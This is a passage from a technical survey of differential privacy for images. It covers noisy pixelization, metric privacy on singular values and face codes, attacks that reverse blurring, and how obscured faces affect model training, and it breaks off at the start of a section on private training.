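Croft and colleagues tried to get a better picture from the same privacy budget. Their program considers many possible versions of each small part of the picture and picks one at random, favouring those that look more like the original. This method is called the exponential mechanism, and it is a standard way to choose privately among options. The program cannot consider every version of a whole picture, since even a colour picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 256^300 of them. They therefore worked on squares of three by three cells and allowed four brightness levels per colour channel, which leaves 262,144 versions for each square and channel.

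At almost every ε, the results looked more like the originals than pictures with Laplace noise did. Blurring the noised pictures afterwards made them more similar still, without weakening the privacy guarantee. But here ε covers the whole picture, and Croft and colleagues describe values up to 1,000 as strong privacy. For their 128 by 128 colour pictures in 16 by 16 blocks, ε = 1,000 corresponds to Laplace noise with a scale of about 49. Fan's default noise is similar, and its ε of 0.5 looks much stricter only because it covers 16 pixels. Croft and colleagues conclude that neighbours and sensitivity may not suit pixels, and that a guarantee based on the distance between pictures is probably a better fit.

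The protected unit can also be as small as a single pixel. In *LDP-Slicing*, Cao, Li and He (2026) split each colour pixel into 24 bits and flip each bit at random, with fewer flips for the bits that affect brightness most. A pixel's ε is the sum of its 24 bits' budgets. They trained a face recogniser on the noised pictures and tested it on LFW, where the task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person and guessing scores 50%.

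| ε per pixel | Accuracy on LFW |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.88% |
| 2.4 | 53.62% |
| 5.2 | 89.31% |
| 20 | 99.75% |
| No protection | 99.77% |

At the default of ε = 20, recognition is almost as good as without protection. The factor e^20 is about 485 million, so the guarantee hardly limits what an attacker can learn about even one pixel. Over the 12,544 pixels of a 112 by 112 face picture, ε adds up to about 251,000. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case guarantee for the whole picture is loose. They argue that random flips disrupt the outlines and textures that identify a person, and in their tests an attacker trying to match a noised picture to a clear photograph did little better than guessing. But that test covers only one attacker, and the recogniser's score of 99.75% shows that the noised pictures still contain a lot of information about identity.

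The guarantee for one original pixel is also weaker than ε = 20. Before flipping any bits, the method removes the coarse brightness, which amounts to subtracting the average of each two-by-two square from its pixels. Each original pixel therefore affects four published pixels, so by composition its bound is ε = 80. The proof gives 20 because it starts from the pixel values after the subtraction.

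### Finer blocks where the people are

*A Parallel Region-Adaptive Differential Privacy Framework for Image Pixelization* (Liu, 2025) keeps Fan's definition of neighbouring images but varies the block size within the picture. An edge detector or a program trained to find people draws a mask that separates simple areas, such as sky or walls, from complex ones, such as people. Simple areas get blocks of b by b pixels. In complex areas, the method divides each block into n by n smaller ones and adds more noise to each, following the same formula.

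Liu tested the method on PPM-100, a set of portraits with accurate outlines of the person. Liu obfuscated the photographs, ran a standard cut-out program on them, and measured the overlap between its result and the true outline, where 1 is a perfect match. With b = 32, n = 8, m = 32 and ε = 0.5, the overlap was 0.949, compared with 0.957 for the original photographs. With uniform blocks, it was close to 0. A version with uniform blocks, run on a graphics processor, took 1/31 to 1/13 of the time Fan reported.

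The improvement in overlap probably comes from the difference in noise between the person and the background. In the background, the noise has a scale of about 16 grey levels. On the person, where the blocks are only 4 by 4 pixels, the scale is 1,020, and nearly nine in ten blocks come out pure black or pure white. The published portrait is therefore a person-shaped patch of static against a fairly smooth background, and the cut-out program probably finds the edge of the static. In this test, Liu also built the mask from the same outlines that served as the correct answer, so the high overlap largely measures how well the published image preserves the mask's shape.

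The privacy budget does not cover that shape. Liu's proof treats the mask as given and relies on parallel composition, the rule that privacy losses do not add up when separate releases use non-overlapping parts of the data. The rule works when those parts are fixed in advance, but here the program draws the mask from the private picture, and changing a few pixels can change the mask. Suppose one picture's mask makes a block coarse and a neighbouring picture's mask makes it fine. The first picture can never produce differing small squares in that block, while the second almost always does. A result that is impossible for one neighbour and likely for the other breaks the definition of differential privacy for every finite ε.

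Liu's proposed compact file format makes the leak more precise because it stores, without noise, the exact share of each block that the mask marks as background. Anyone with the file can recover the approximate silhouette of everyone in the picture, even if m is large enough to cover them. Liu acknowledges that body contours may remain recognisable and does not claim to prevent all recognition, but presents this as a difference between formal privacy and what people can perceive. The formal guarantee also fails when the mask comes from the picture. Reilly and Fan had found a similar gap in another method, whose guarantee does not cover how it groups the picture's grey levels before sampling pixels.

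Liu tested face recognition with different settings from those used to test picture quality. A ready-made recognition network tried to match one obfuscated picture of each of 100 people from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, to a clear one. It identified 89% of them from unprotected grey pictures and 43% with b = 16, n = 4 and ε = 5. Liu set m = 1 for this test because a larger m would have pushed accuracy down to about 1% everywhere. At m = 1, the noise on the face has a scale of about 3 grey levels, so most of the protection came from the blocks. Unlike Fan's attacker, the network had never trained on obfuscated faces.

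The guarantee holds if the mask does not depend on the private picture. The operator of a fixed street camera could mark the road and the pavement once, from a public map, and use the same mask for every photograph. An owner who wants the mask to follow the people in a picture has to use part of ε to draw it. One way is to use that part to make a coarse noised version, draw the mask from that version, and use the rest of ε for the fine blocks. An even split would double the noise on each fine block, and the mask would follow the people less closely than one drawn from the original picture.

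## Can a narrower guarantee make individual pictures releasable?

Noise strong enough to hide every possible difference between two photographs also hides what the photographs show. Several researchers have therefore narrowed the guarantee to cover some differences, such as whose face is in the picture, but not others, such as whether the person is smiling. The value of this narrower guarantee depends on which differences it covers and which parts of the picture are released without noise.

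### A bound that grows with distance

Metric privacy loosens the bound as two inputs grow further apart. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for every pair of inputs x and x′ and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S],

where d is a distance that the designer chooses. Its best-known use is in location data. A weather app needs to know which town the user is in, but not which house. At ε = 0.01 per metre, the probability of any published position differs by a factor of at most 2.7 between two houses 100 metres apart, but by up to 22,000 between two places a kilometre apart. Ordinary differential privacy is the special case in which d counts the records that differ, as *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy* (2014) explains.

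The value of this kind of ε depends on the unit of distance. If the app measures the same distances in centimetres instead of metres, ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 and the protection stays the same. *Matching Under Metric Privacy* (2026) therefore expresses ε as ln(c)/r, where r is a chosen radius and c is the largest factor by which probabilities may differ for inputs within that radius. Most people can judge whether a radius of 100 metres is enough for them, but a radius between two pictures is much harder to judge.

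### Noise on singular values

Fan (2019), in *Practical Image Obfuscation with Provable Privacy*, applied metric privacy to pictures because the earlier method of pixelization with noise gave poor images, which Fan blamed on an overly strong privacy model. The new method relies on singular value decomposition, which writes a picture as a sum of layers. Each layer is a pattern of rows multiplied by a pattern of columns, and one number, the singular value, sets its strength. The method has three steps:

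1. Decompose the picture and keep only the few strongest layers.
2. Treat their singular values as a point in space and move the point in a random direction. With i layers, the average length of the move is i/ε.
3. Rebuild the picture from the noisy strengths and the original patterns.

The distance d is the straight-line distance between two pictures' lists of singular values. A plain grey picture of 92 by 112 pixels has only one nonzero singular value, equal to its grey level times the square root of the number of pixels (about 101.5). If brightness runs from 0 to 255, making the picture one grey level brighter, a change no viewer would notice, moves it 101.5 units. At ε = 0.5, the bound between the two pictures is a factor of e^51, which is no protection. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the same change is 0.4 units and the bound is a factor of 1.2.

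A distance closer to human vision would be easier to interpret. In a user survey, *Image Obfuscation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2020) found that two image-similarity scores, SSIM and HaarPSI, best matched what people perceived. But metric privacy needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), and a similarity score may not.

A more serious weakness is that the row and column patterns get no noise. Croft and colleagues point out that this could leak information and that nobody had investigated how much. A face of 92 by 112 pixels reduced to four layers has four noisy strengths and 816 exact pattern values. A picture and its mirror image, for example, have identical singular values, so the distance between them is zero and the definition requires identical output probabilities. But their published versions will be mirror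 images of each other, which anyone can tell apart. The theorem therefore holds for the list of singular values and not for the picture.

### Four methods compared on faces and irises

Reilly and Fan compared the singular-value method with pixelization and two other methods. One publishes a random sample of the pixels and interpolates the rest. The other, Snow, turns a random share of the pixels grey and leaves a share δ untouched.

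They ran the recognition attack against each method on the AT&T faces, again with a network trained on obfuscated pictures. On CASIA-IrisV2, which has 2,400 eye pictures of 60 people, they checked whether standard iris-recognition software would match an obfuscated picture to clear pictures of the same person, which could let a thief unlock that person's account. They also measured how far the obfuscation shifted a program's estimate of where the eye was looking.

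| ε | Faces identified: pixelization | Faces identified: pixel sampling | Faces identified: singular values | Gaze error: pixelization | Gaze error: pixel sampling | Gaze error: singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9% | 3% | 3% | 4.3° | 10.4° | 44.4° |
| 0.1 | 10% | 11% | 58% | 4.4° | 10.9° | 21.5° |
| 0.5 | 68% | 35% | 63% | 5.8° | 5.7° | 2.6° |
| 1 | 68% | 51% | 56% | 5.1° | 5.1° | 2.2° |
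| 10 | 81% | 83% | 60% | 4.5° | 2.7° | 2.1° |

For the singular-value method, the share of faces identified hardly changes between ε = 0.1 and ε = 10, although the noise shrinks a hundredfold. At these settings, most of the protection probably comes from discarding all but four layers, which ε does not measure.

The method did best on irises. From ε = 0.5 upwards, its gaze error was about half that of pixelization, and the recognition software matched no irises from either method. This comparison is fair whatever ε means for each method, because both were measured on the same pictures. But the iris software had not been trained on obfuscated images, as the face network had. An attacker who adapted to the obfuscation might match some irises.

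The results for Snow show how little protection a guarantee with a large δ provides. At δ = 0.8, the software accepted 10% of the irises. After Reilly and Fan ran a simple filter that removes isolated grey specks, the software accepted 77%. The filter is post-processing, so it doesn't change the formal guarantee, but that guarantee already offered almost no protection because Snow publishes 80% of the pixels unaltered at this δ.

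### Noise on a face's code

A face generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into a realistic face. Similar codes give similar faces, so noise on the code produces a different face, where noise on pixels produces static. Li and Clifton (2021), in *Differentially Private Imaging via Latent Space Manipulation*, describe their method as the first to give ε-differential privacy "for the person". It works as follows:

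1. **Encode.** Start from a random code and let StyleGAN, a public face generator, draw the face. Adjust the code until the drawing and the photograph look alike to a standard image network. The final code has 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers.
2. **Bound.** Clip each number to the range found in 3,500 public face photographs, or to a narrower part of it.
3. **Add noise.** Add Laplace noise to each number, scaled to the width of its range and its share of ε.
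4. **Decode.** Clip the noisy numbers again and let StyleGAN draw the face.

The Laplace mechanism scales its noise to the largest possible difference between two codes. Li and Clifton note that the largest difference seen in public photographs is not enough, because an unusual picture, such as someone standing on their head, could fall outside it and remain recognisable. Clipping each code to a fixed range before adding noise limits the difference for any picture, but it heavily distorts unusual ones. When Li and Clifton ran the method on a picture of a dog, it returned a human face.

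Decoding does not weaken the privacy guarantee because StyleGAN receives only the noisy code. Its weights come from other people's public photographs, so it cannot reveal anything about the person beyond what is in the noisy code. This is the post-processing rule, and it depends on Li and Clifton's assumption that the person was not in StyleGAN's training data. It also requires that no later step uses the original photograph, so an owner who generates ten faces and publishes the one most like the original breaks the guarantee.

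One photograph can change all 9,216 numbers, so the budgets for each number add up. In the poster *Differentially Private Imaging*, Li and Clifton show faces with a budget of 1, 4 or 16 per number, for a total ε of 9,216, 36,864 or 147,456. They found the pictures not very useful at ε of 5,000 or below. They argue that a large ε is acceptable when the picture could show any of thousands of people, and that identifying someone among that many people is infeasible even at ε = 9,216.

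The theorem does not support that argument, and a rough calculation counts against it. With a budget of 1 per number, the noise on each number is as wide as the number's range. Suppose two candidates' codes differ by a tenth of the range in every number. Each number reveals little, but an attacker who combined all 9,216 could separate the candidates by nearly ten standard deviations. The task would be harder in practice, because the attacker would have to recover the noisy code from the published face and would usually have a different photograph of each candidate. Li and Clifton measured image quality but not re-identification, so how much harder is unknown.

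Their printed algorithm also differs from their description. It clips only after adding the noise, and it multiplies the noise by each number's share of the budget when it should divide by that share. With equal shares, anyone who followed the algorithm literally would add about 85 million times too little noise.

Croft and colleagues use a generator that has learned a fixed set of people. It takes a person's identity as input, and its next layer converts that identity into facial features, to which they add noise. A new face must first be approximated as a weighted mixture of the known people. To measure the distance between two people, they divide the difference in each feature by that feature's range and average the results, which gives a number between 0 and 1. At ε = 300, the probability of any given output can differ by at most a factor of 20 between two people at distance 0.01, and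 by at most e^300 between two people at distance 1. In tests on two sets of about 70 people each, training an attacker on obfuscated faces instead of clear ones improved its results only when ε was above about 300.

### What the code leaves out

The guarantee in these methods makes two codes hard to tell apart, and anything the code does not describe gets no noise. Croft and colleagues chose test photographs in which everyone wears a shirt of the same colour, because a recognition network might otherwise have identified people by their clothes. In one version of their method, the generator also receives the person's gender without noise so that the new face keeps it.

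Li and Clifton's main example is a holiday-style photograph in which they replace only a bystander's face, leaving the bystander's clothes, companions and surroundings unchanged. Pasting the new face into the photograph is not post-processing, because it uses the original pixels around the face, which are published unprotected. Li and Clifton describe blending the lighting at the edges as post-processing too, but it avoids further privacy loss only if the blending program works from the noisy face and from pixels that the owner has already decided to publish.

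An unaltered background also lets an attacker link pictures. Croft and colleagues consider a photograph uploaded to two websites that each replace the face independently. The matching background shows that both faces stand for the same person, so the attacker can combine them, and the two ε values must be added together.

### Guessing the range of an encoder

Li and Clifton could bound the code by clipping it. Others have tried to bound the encoder, the network that turns a photograph into a code, but several of their proofs fail. *Perceptual Indistinguishability-Net (PI-Net)* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applies metric privacy to StyleGAN codes, using straight-line distance. Before noise is added, a second network rearranges the codes so that faces sharing chosen attributes, such as "young" and "smiling", lie close together. The noise then tends to change the identity but keep those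 attributes.

The proof needs a limit on how much this second network can stretch the distance between two codes. Chen and colleagues impose one by clipping the difference between two encoded images. But someone releasing a photograph has only one image, so there is no difference to clip, and PI-Net's stated ε therefore lacks a valid proof. DP-SGD avoids this problem because it clips each example's gradient on its own. Chen and colleagues also considered training the network to limit stretching, but rejected this because each group of faces needed its own limit.

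Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *DP-Image*, encode a photograph into the same kind of 9,216-number code and treat any two images as neighbours. They could not calculate the largest possible distance between two codes, so they measured distances between the codes of 1,000 public face photographs. The average ℓ1 distance was about 10,000, and they used the largest, 17,995, as the sensitivity.

The largest distance in a sample is probably smaller than the true maximum. If two faces outside the sample are 36,000 apart, their probabilities of producing the same output can differ by a factor of e^(2ε), which exceeds the theorem's bound of e^ε. The noise still gives metric privacy for the distance between codes, but no one can state a single ε that covers every face. Clipping the codes would fix this but greatly increase the sensitivity. The code values in one example lie between −20 and 20,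 and clipping every number to that range would make the sensitivity 368,640, about twenty times the estimate.

Even with the estimate, the values of ε are enormous. At a noise scale of 0.2, or an ε of about 90,000, two face-recognition programs still matched most faces to the original person. At a scale of 1, or an ε of about 18,000, the programs matched most faces to someone else. Neither program had been trained on noised faces.

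To get more natural faces, Liu and colleagues also tried adding noise only to the 3,584 numbers that seemed most related to identity. The other 5,632 are unchanged, and the guarantee does not cover them. *Enhancing Privacy in Semantic Communication over Wiretap Channels leveraging Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a similar approach in *IdentityDP*, which separates identity from the other facial features and perturbs the identity part. Any trace of identity left in the other features then reaches the viewer without noise.

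An estimate taken from the private pictures is worse. *Contextualize differential privacy in image database* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) compresses each picture to a short list of numbers, measures the range of each number across the database, and scales the noise to that range. If one unusual picture sets the largest value, removing it reduces the noise on every other picture, so the amount of noise reveals something about that picture. The method also gives each number the full ε, so a picture described by 50 numbers would have a total of 50ε even if the ranges were known in advance.

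### Hiding among similar faces

An older approach, k-anonymity, promises that a published face could belong to any of at least k people. For pictures, this usually means averaging k similar faces, so that an attacker has at most a 1/k chance of naming the right person. Croft and colleagues showed how this fails when two organisations publish the same person's face separately. The attacker looks for people who appear in both groups, and in Croft and colleagues' test the success rate rose far above 1/k.

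*Hiding Among Your Neighbors* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) adds differential privacy to k-anonymity. The method takes a random sample of reference photographs and finds the k faces most like the private one. These neighbours vote on 13 attributes, such as hair colour, glasses and beard, and the exponential mechanism picks attributes at random, favouring those with more votes. An editing network then changes the private photograph to match the chosen attributes.

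The program adds noise to the votes, which limits what the result reveals about the reference photographs. But the person who needs protecting is in the private photograph, which the program uses without noise, first to find the neighbours and then as the starting point for the edit. Even at ε = 0, when the program picks attributes completely at random, it still edits the original face, so two very different people would get visibly different results at any ε.

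### Is a looser promise worth having?

The main defence of metric privacy is that the strict definition leaves nothing useful to share. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) argues that when each person submits a single record, a small ε makes every record indistinguishable from every other and the collected data essentially useless. An owner who wants to share a photograph would then probably blur it, which gives no privacy bound. The looser bound of metric privacy at least covers attacks that nobody has tried yet.

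Defenders can also point out that ordinary differential privacy already loosens with distance. At ε = 0.1, the probability of an output may differ by a factor of e^100 between two databases that differ in 1,000 records. This is acceptable because the aim is to hide one record. Metric privacy applies the same reasoning within a picture, hiding small differences and letting large ones show. It keeps the composition and post-processing rules of ordinary differential privacy. *Metric Differential Privacy at the User-Level Via the Earth Mover's Distance* (2024) adds that a metrically private procedure also satisfies ordinary differential privacy, though perhaps with a higher ε. For pictures, the ordinary ε is the stated ε times the largest distance between any two inputs.

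The main objection is that values of ε under different distances cannot be compared. Chen and colleagues compared PI-Net with Fan's pixelization and singular-value methods at equal ε, using FID, which measures how far generated images lie from real ones in a network's feature space (lower is better). At ε = 1, PI-Net scored 59, the singular-value method 250 and pixelization 442. But ε = 1 refers to a few pixels in pixelization, a unit of singular-value distance in the singular-value method and a unit of code distance in PI-Net. PI-Net's score also barely changed at ε = 0.1, where it was 61, because StyleGAN generates a clean face however much noise the code has. The scores are evidence that PI-Net makes better-looking pictures, but not that it does so at the same level of privacy.

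According to *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023), two guarantees can be ranked if one distance is never larger than the other for any pair of inputs. Distances based on singular values and face codes probably fail this test. A face and its mirror image have the same singular values but usually different codes, while a slightly brighter copy can be 100 units from the original in singular values and have nearly the same code.

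*BRR* (2021), which addresses the same problem for text, proposes rescaling ε so that either ε times the average distance or ε times the largest distance is equal for the two methods. These options can give different answers, and neither ensures that a given pair of inputs gets equal protection under both methods. The table uses the largest distance, which gives the bound for the two most different inputs.

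| Method | Stated ε | What the stated ε covers | ε between the most different inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelization, 256 × 256 picture | 0.5 | any 16 pixels | 2,048 |
| Singular values, 92 × 112 picture | 0.5 | one unit of distance | 51 or about 12,900, depending on the brightness scale |
| Croft and colleagues | 300 | any two people's features | 300 |
| Li and Clifton | 9,216 | any two clipped codes | 9,216 |
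| DP-Image, noise scale 1 | 17,995 | any two codes in a sample of 1,000 faces | at least 17,995 |

The singular-value method has the lowest figure in the table only because it adds noise to four numbers and publishes the patterns without noise. For every method, the bound for the most different pairs of inputs is far too loose to limit an attacker, so any protection for those pairs has to come from the practical difficulty of an attack.

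The looser bound also protects people unequally. According to *Metric Differential Privacy at the User-Level Via the Earth Mover's Distance*, ordinary differential privacy may protect better where records differ widely, as medical records do. Similarly, a person with a rare facial feature, such as a large scar, may have a code far from everyone else's. The bound is loosest for that person, who is also the easiest to recognise. Clipping the codes, as Li and Clifton do, limits how far away such a face can be, but it distorts that face more than any other.

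## What happens to models trained on photographs with obscured faces?

Publishers who release photographs of real people mostly blur the faces and number plates, which gives no differential privacy guarantee. Google automatically blurs every Street View image. Frome et al. (2009), in *Large-Scale Privacy Protection in Google Street View*, reported that the system sufficiently blurred more than 89% of the faces in test images, so up to one face in nine may have stayed recognisable. *Protecting Privacy in the World of Better Maps* (2019) gives a figure above 99% for Mapillary's own street images. Meta's *EgoBlur* offers two open models that find and blur faces and plates.

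Research datasets follow the same practice. Piergiovanni and Ryoo (2020), in *AViD Dataset*, blurred every face in 450,000 video clips of human actions. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, made a face-blurred version of ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 1,000 categories used to train and compare image classifiers. Only three of the categories are about people, but 243,198 of the 1,431,093 pictures, or 17%, show at least one face. A face detector proposed the areas to blur, and paid workers corrected them. In 20 categories chosen as difficult, the detector alone missed about two faces per 50 pictures, and the workers cut that to one. Yang and colleagues state that blurring gives no formal guarantee of privacy, because height or clothing may still identify someone, and they worry that people will assume it does.

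No institution appears to have published a set of real photographs under differential privacy. The privacy blogger Ted keeps *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*. Its main part covers projects with a documented ε from Apple, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, the US Census Bureau, the Wikimedia Foundation and others, which produce statistics, synthetic tables and models that predict text, but no pictures. The closest entry in the rest of the list is an Apple project that learns which scenes are iconic, at ε = 1, to help its apps choose key photos, and it releases no photographs either.

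### How to undo a blur

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, so a blurred grey face of 100 by 100 pixels still has 10,000 values. Anyone who knows the weights has 10,000 equations for 10,000 unknowns, and solving them in exact arithmetic recovers the original face. Pixelizing the same face into a 4 by 4 grid of blocks leaves only 16 equations, which a vast number of different faces would satisfy.

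Real blurring software rounds its results, which destroys some information. PIL, a widely used image library, blurs the rows three times and the columns three times, and rounds after every pass. In *Privacy Blur* (December 2025), researchers at Meta showed that an attacker can approximately reverse this too:

1. Start with random static as a guess at the original picture.
2. Blur the guess exactly as the publisher's software would, including the rounding.
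3. Compare the result with the published picture and adjust the guess to reduce the difference.
4. Repeat 5,000 times.

Rounding gives no useful signal about which way to adjust the guess, so the program ignores rounding at step 3. The attacker has to know the software, its settings and the blurred area. This is a strong assumption, but some publishers release their blurring code with the data, and an attacker can sometimes find the area by eye.

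The researchers demonstrated the attack on faces but measured its success on digits and number plates, because they considered it unethical to test how often they could recognise real people. On 400 number plates, a program trained to read clear plates got 35% of the characters right after a light blur and 88% after the attack reversed the blur. With a stronger blur, the figures were 26% and 60%. With a 4 by 4 grid, the program got 24.6% right both before and after the attack, and it got 22% right even on plates reduced to a single flat colour.

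A second attack used a classifier trained on obscured pictures with the correct labels. The table shows both attacks alongside the accuracy of models trained on pictures with obscured faces. The digits come from house numbers in Street View. Pose estimation, which matches pixels to points on a body, is scored from 0 to 100.

| Method | Plate characters read after reversal | House digits identified | ImageNet accuracy | Pose score |
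|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | | 94% | 75.9% | 63.5 |
| Light blur | 88% | 84% | 75.0% | 61.7 |
| 4 × 4 grid with noise | 24.5% | 49% | 75.3% | 61.4 |
| One flat colour | 22% | 20% | 75.4% | 61.2 |
| Black box | not tested | not tested | 75.1% | 61.0 |

The noise contributes little to the protection. The attacker identified 55% of the house digits from the 4 by 4 grid without noise and 49% with it. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the figures were 84% and 81%. Fan had proposed this method with a formal guarantee, but *Privacy Blur* gives no ε for it. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.04, or about 10 grey levels if brightness runs from 0 to 1. Hiding any difference between two grey faces at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ would take a standard deviation of about 39, nearly a thousand times as much. At 0.04, the ε for the whole face is above 5,000.

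The researchers regard differential privacy between any two faces as stricter than necessary. They instead bound how much the obscured photographs of one person overlap with those of another. The bound tightens with more noise, but it also depends on how different the two people's photographs were before they were obscured, so a publisher cannot state one value that holds for everyone.

An attacker can use knowledge of what faces look like to restore obscured ones. Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022), in *Fantômas*, trained a network on pairs of clear and obscured faces of 4,500 celebrities, then used it to restore obscured faces of 300 others. The attacker only needed to be able to run pictures through the obscuring method, as anyone can on a website that obscures faces automatically, without knowing which method it was. Of 15 methods, 11 were at least partly reversible, including pixelization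 and Fan's pixelization with noise. *Privacy Blur* could not reverse pixelization because its attack looks for any picture that produces the published one when pixelized, and the pixelized picture itself does. Todt's network instead fills in what faces usually have in common, such as matching eye colour.

The four methods that resisted restoration either averaged several people's faces or generated a new face. Recognition after restoration stayed at or below 15% for all four. Todt and colleagues add that a formal proof can protect the wrong information when it defines neighbouring images as differing in one pixel, as in the Snow method, because the attacker wants to know who is in the picture, not the colour of a pixel.

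### What a model loses when faces are hidden

Hiding faces lowers an object classifier's accuracy only slightly. Yang and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on the original ImageNet, on a version with blurred faces, and on a version with a grey box over each face, testing each network on pictures treated in the same way. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the original pictures, 69.4% with blurring and 69.1% with grey boxes. Networks trained on blurred pictures also worked equally well as a starting point for other tasks, such as recognising scenes or finding objects.

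The differences between methods in the table above are too small to support a ranking. *Privacy Blur* concludes that blurring preserves the most accuracy, but blurring has the lowest ImageNet score in its own results. In another test, a model trained on 2.1 billion captioned web pictures recognised 39.0% of traffic signs when the faces in those pictures were blurred and 35.5% when they were clear. Blurred faces cannot teach a model anything about traffic signs, so differences of a few points on such a test are probably due to chance.

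Covering faces with a flat colour or a black box lowers ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point, so a publisher who only wants to train object classifiers gains almost nothing by keeping a noisy version of the face. The box is also more private because its contents are the same whoever is behind it, which amounts to ε = 0 for everything inside. Its position and size still show that someone was there.

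Models lose more accuracy when blurring hides more of the image. Yang and colleagues measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct category is among the network's first five guesses. It fell by 0.3 points in ImageNet categories where the blur covers less than 1% of the picture, and by 4 points where it covers 8% or more. The drop was larger still for objects that people hold or wear against the face, at 8.7 points for masks and 8.9 for harmonicas.

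Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, trained models on pictures with faces or whole bodies hidden, then tested them on unaltered pictures, which is closer to how a company would use such data. They also tried replacing people with artificial ones made by *DeepPrivacy2* (2022), a generator that uses only the surroundings and the pose, not the original face or body. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how well the models find and outline people or locate points on their bodies.

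| Task | Originals | Faces blurred | Faces replaced | Bodies blurred | Bodies replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining people, Cityscapes street scenes | 35.0 | 34.9 | 35.0 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| Outlining people, BDD100K street scenes | 32.0 | 31.7 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 12.8 |
| Locating body points, COCO everyday photos | 65.2 | 53.5 | 60.6 | 4.4 | 15.6 |

Most people in the street scenes fill less than 1% of the picture, and many face away from the camera. People in COCO are larger and often face it. The missing eyes and noses explain only part of the drop there, because the models also became worse at detecting people at all. Hukkelås and Lindseth think the models learned to treat blur as a sign of a person, and clear photographs have no blur. *Privacy Blur* reports a much smaller loss in pose score, about two points, but for a different task and training recipe.

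Blurring whole bodies in training photographs destroys a model's ability to detect people, but does little harm to a model that doesn't need to detect them. When Hukkelås and Lindseth removed people from the list of objects to detect, hiding bodies did not affect the detection of cars, buses or trucks. A city could therefore hide every pedestrian in photographs used to train a detector of damaged road surfaces, but this would not work for automatic brakes, which must detect pedestrians.

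Replacing faces with generated ones seems to preserve both accuracy and privacy better than blurring them. Replacement preserved more accuracy on COCO, and an earlier version of the same generator was among the four methods that Todt's network could not reverse. However, replacement leaves the person's clothes and build in the picture, and any face the detector misses stays visible.

Tasks that depend on the face itself suffer most. Before blurring AViD, Piergiovanni and Ryoo removed actions such as smiling, putting on make-up and brushing teeth, because they would be extremely hard to recognise afterwards. They kept the eating action, which can still be recognised from the hands and the scene. Gaze estimation also suffers, because a close-up of an eye has no background to leave untouched. In Reilly and Fan's comparison, the strongest singular-value noise made gaze estimates very inaccurate.

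### Noise over the whole picture

Obscuring a face leaves the rest of a photograph unchanged. Differential privacy for the whole photograph adds noise to every value, so a classifier can find a pattern only by pooling many pictures. Averaging n pictures divides the noise by √n. For a 256 by 256 grey picture divided into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, the Laplace mechanism at ε = 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 92,000 grey levels to each block. Reducing the noise in a category's average picture to about 10 grey levels would take some 85 million photographs of that category. ImageNet has about 1,400 per category, more than four orders of magnitude fewer, though a classifier may not need the average picture to be that accurate.

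Even under Fan's much weaker guarantee, the network used to attack the noised handwritten digits lost more than half its accuracy. A digit reader trained on the released pictures would lose as much.

Maris, Matsuda and Yasumoto (2023), in *Differentially Private Cross-camera Person Re-identification*, report a far better result. Person re-identification means using a snapshot of a pedestrian to find the same person in a gallery of pictures from other cameras. A city might use it to count the visitors who walk from one square to another. The researchers wanted a gallery that would still work for this but would reveal little about people's gender, age or ethnicity to a thief.

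They used the strictest definition, in which any two pictures are neighbours. In one version, they merged pixels into blocks of 2 by 2, cut each colour channel from 256 levels to 8, and added Laplace noise to the training, gallery and search pictures. They then tested a standard recogniser and one that averages each person's gallery pictures into a single code. The last column shows the highest accuracy the guarantee allows when the search picture is equally likely to show any of 100 people. The test included more people, so its limit is lower.

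| ε | Correct first match: standard | Correct first match: averaged | Gender identified | Highest match rate the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, only fewer pixels and colours | 90.7% | 97.7% | 78.3% | |
| 1,000,000 | 68.2% | 93.2% | 65.5% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 38.4% | 78.4% | 64.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 38.2% | 77.6% | 63.4% | 2.7% |
| 0.001 | 39.0% | 78.6% | 63.5% | 1.0% |

The results for ε = 1 and ε = 0.001 cannot be right if the pictures had the stated protection. At ε = 0.001, the noise has a scale of about 700 million, and nothing recognisable should survive it. No recogniser can beat the limit in the last column, even by averaging the gallery, because the search picture is noised too. The same problem appears in the test on FairFace, a set of face photographs with equal numbers of men and women. A classifier identified gender correctly 66% of the time at ε = 0.001, when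 the guarantee allows barely more than 50%.

Maris and colleagues attribute the flat results below ε = 1,000 to a natural limit on the effect of pixel noise, and cite an observation that all small values of ε behave alike. But if the noise worked as described, the results would level off near those of random guessing. A fault in how the program added or stored the noise is a more likely cause. Their formula for the sensitivity also multiplies the ranges of the three colour channels where it should add them, but this error changes the noise far too little to explain the results.

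A correct version of the method would fail at re-identification, because a guarantee that hides who is in a picture also prevents anyone from matching it to another picture of the same person. But the city in the example doesn't need the gallery. An operator trusted with the original footage could count the visitors who walk from one square to another and publish that count with a little noise, without releasing any pictures.

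## What does it cost to train an image classifier privately?

A hospital can publish a diagnostic program trained on its X-rays without releasing the X-rays. The noise added during training is spread over thousands of pictures, so it does much less damage than noise added to a single photograph. The loss in accuracy still ranges from under one percentage point to about 45, depending on the task, the size of the collection and whether training starts from a model already trained on other pictures. Private training also takes more computing time.

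### One training step

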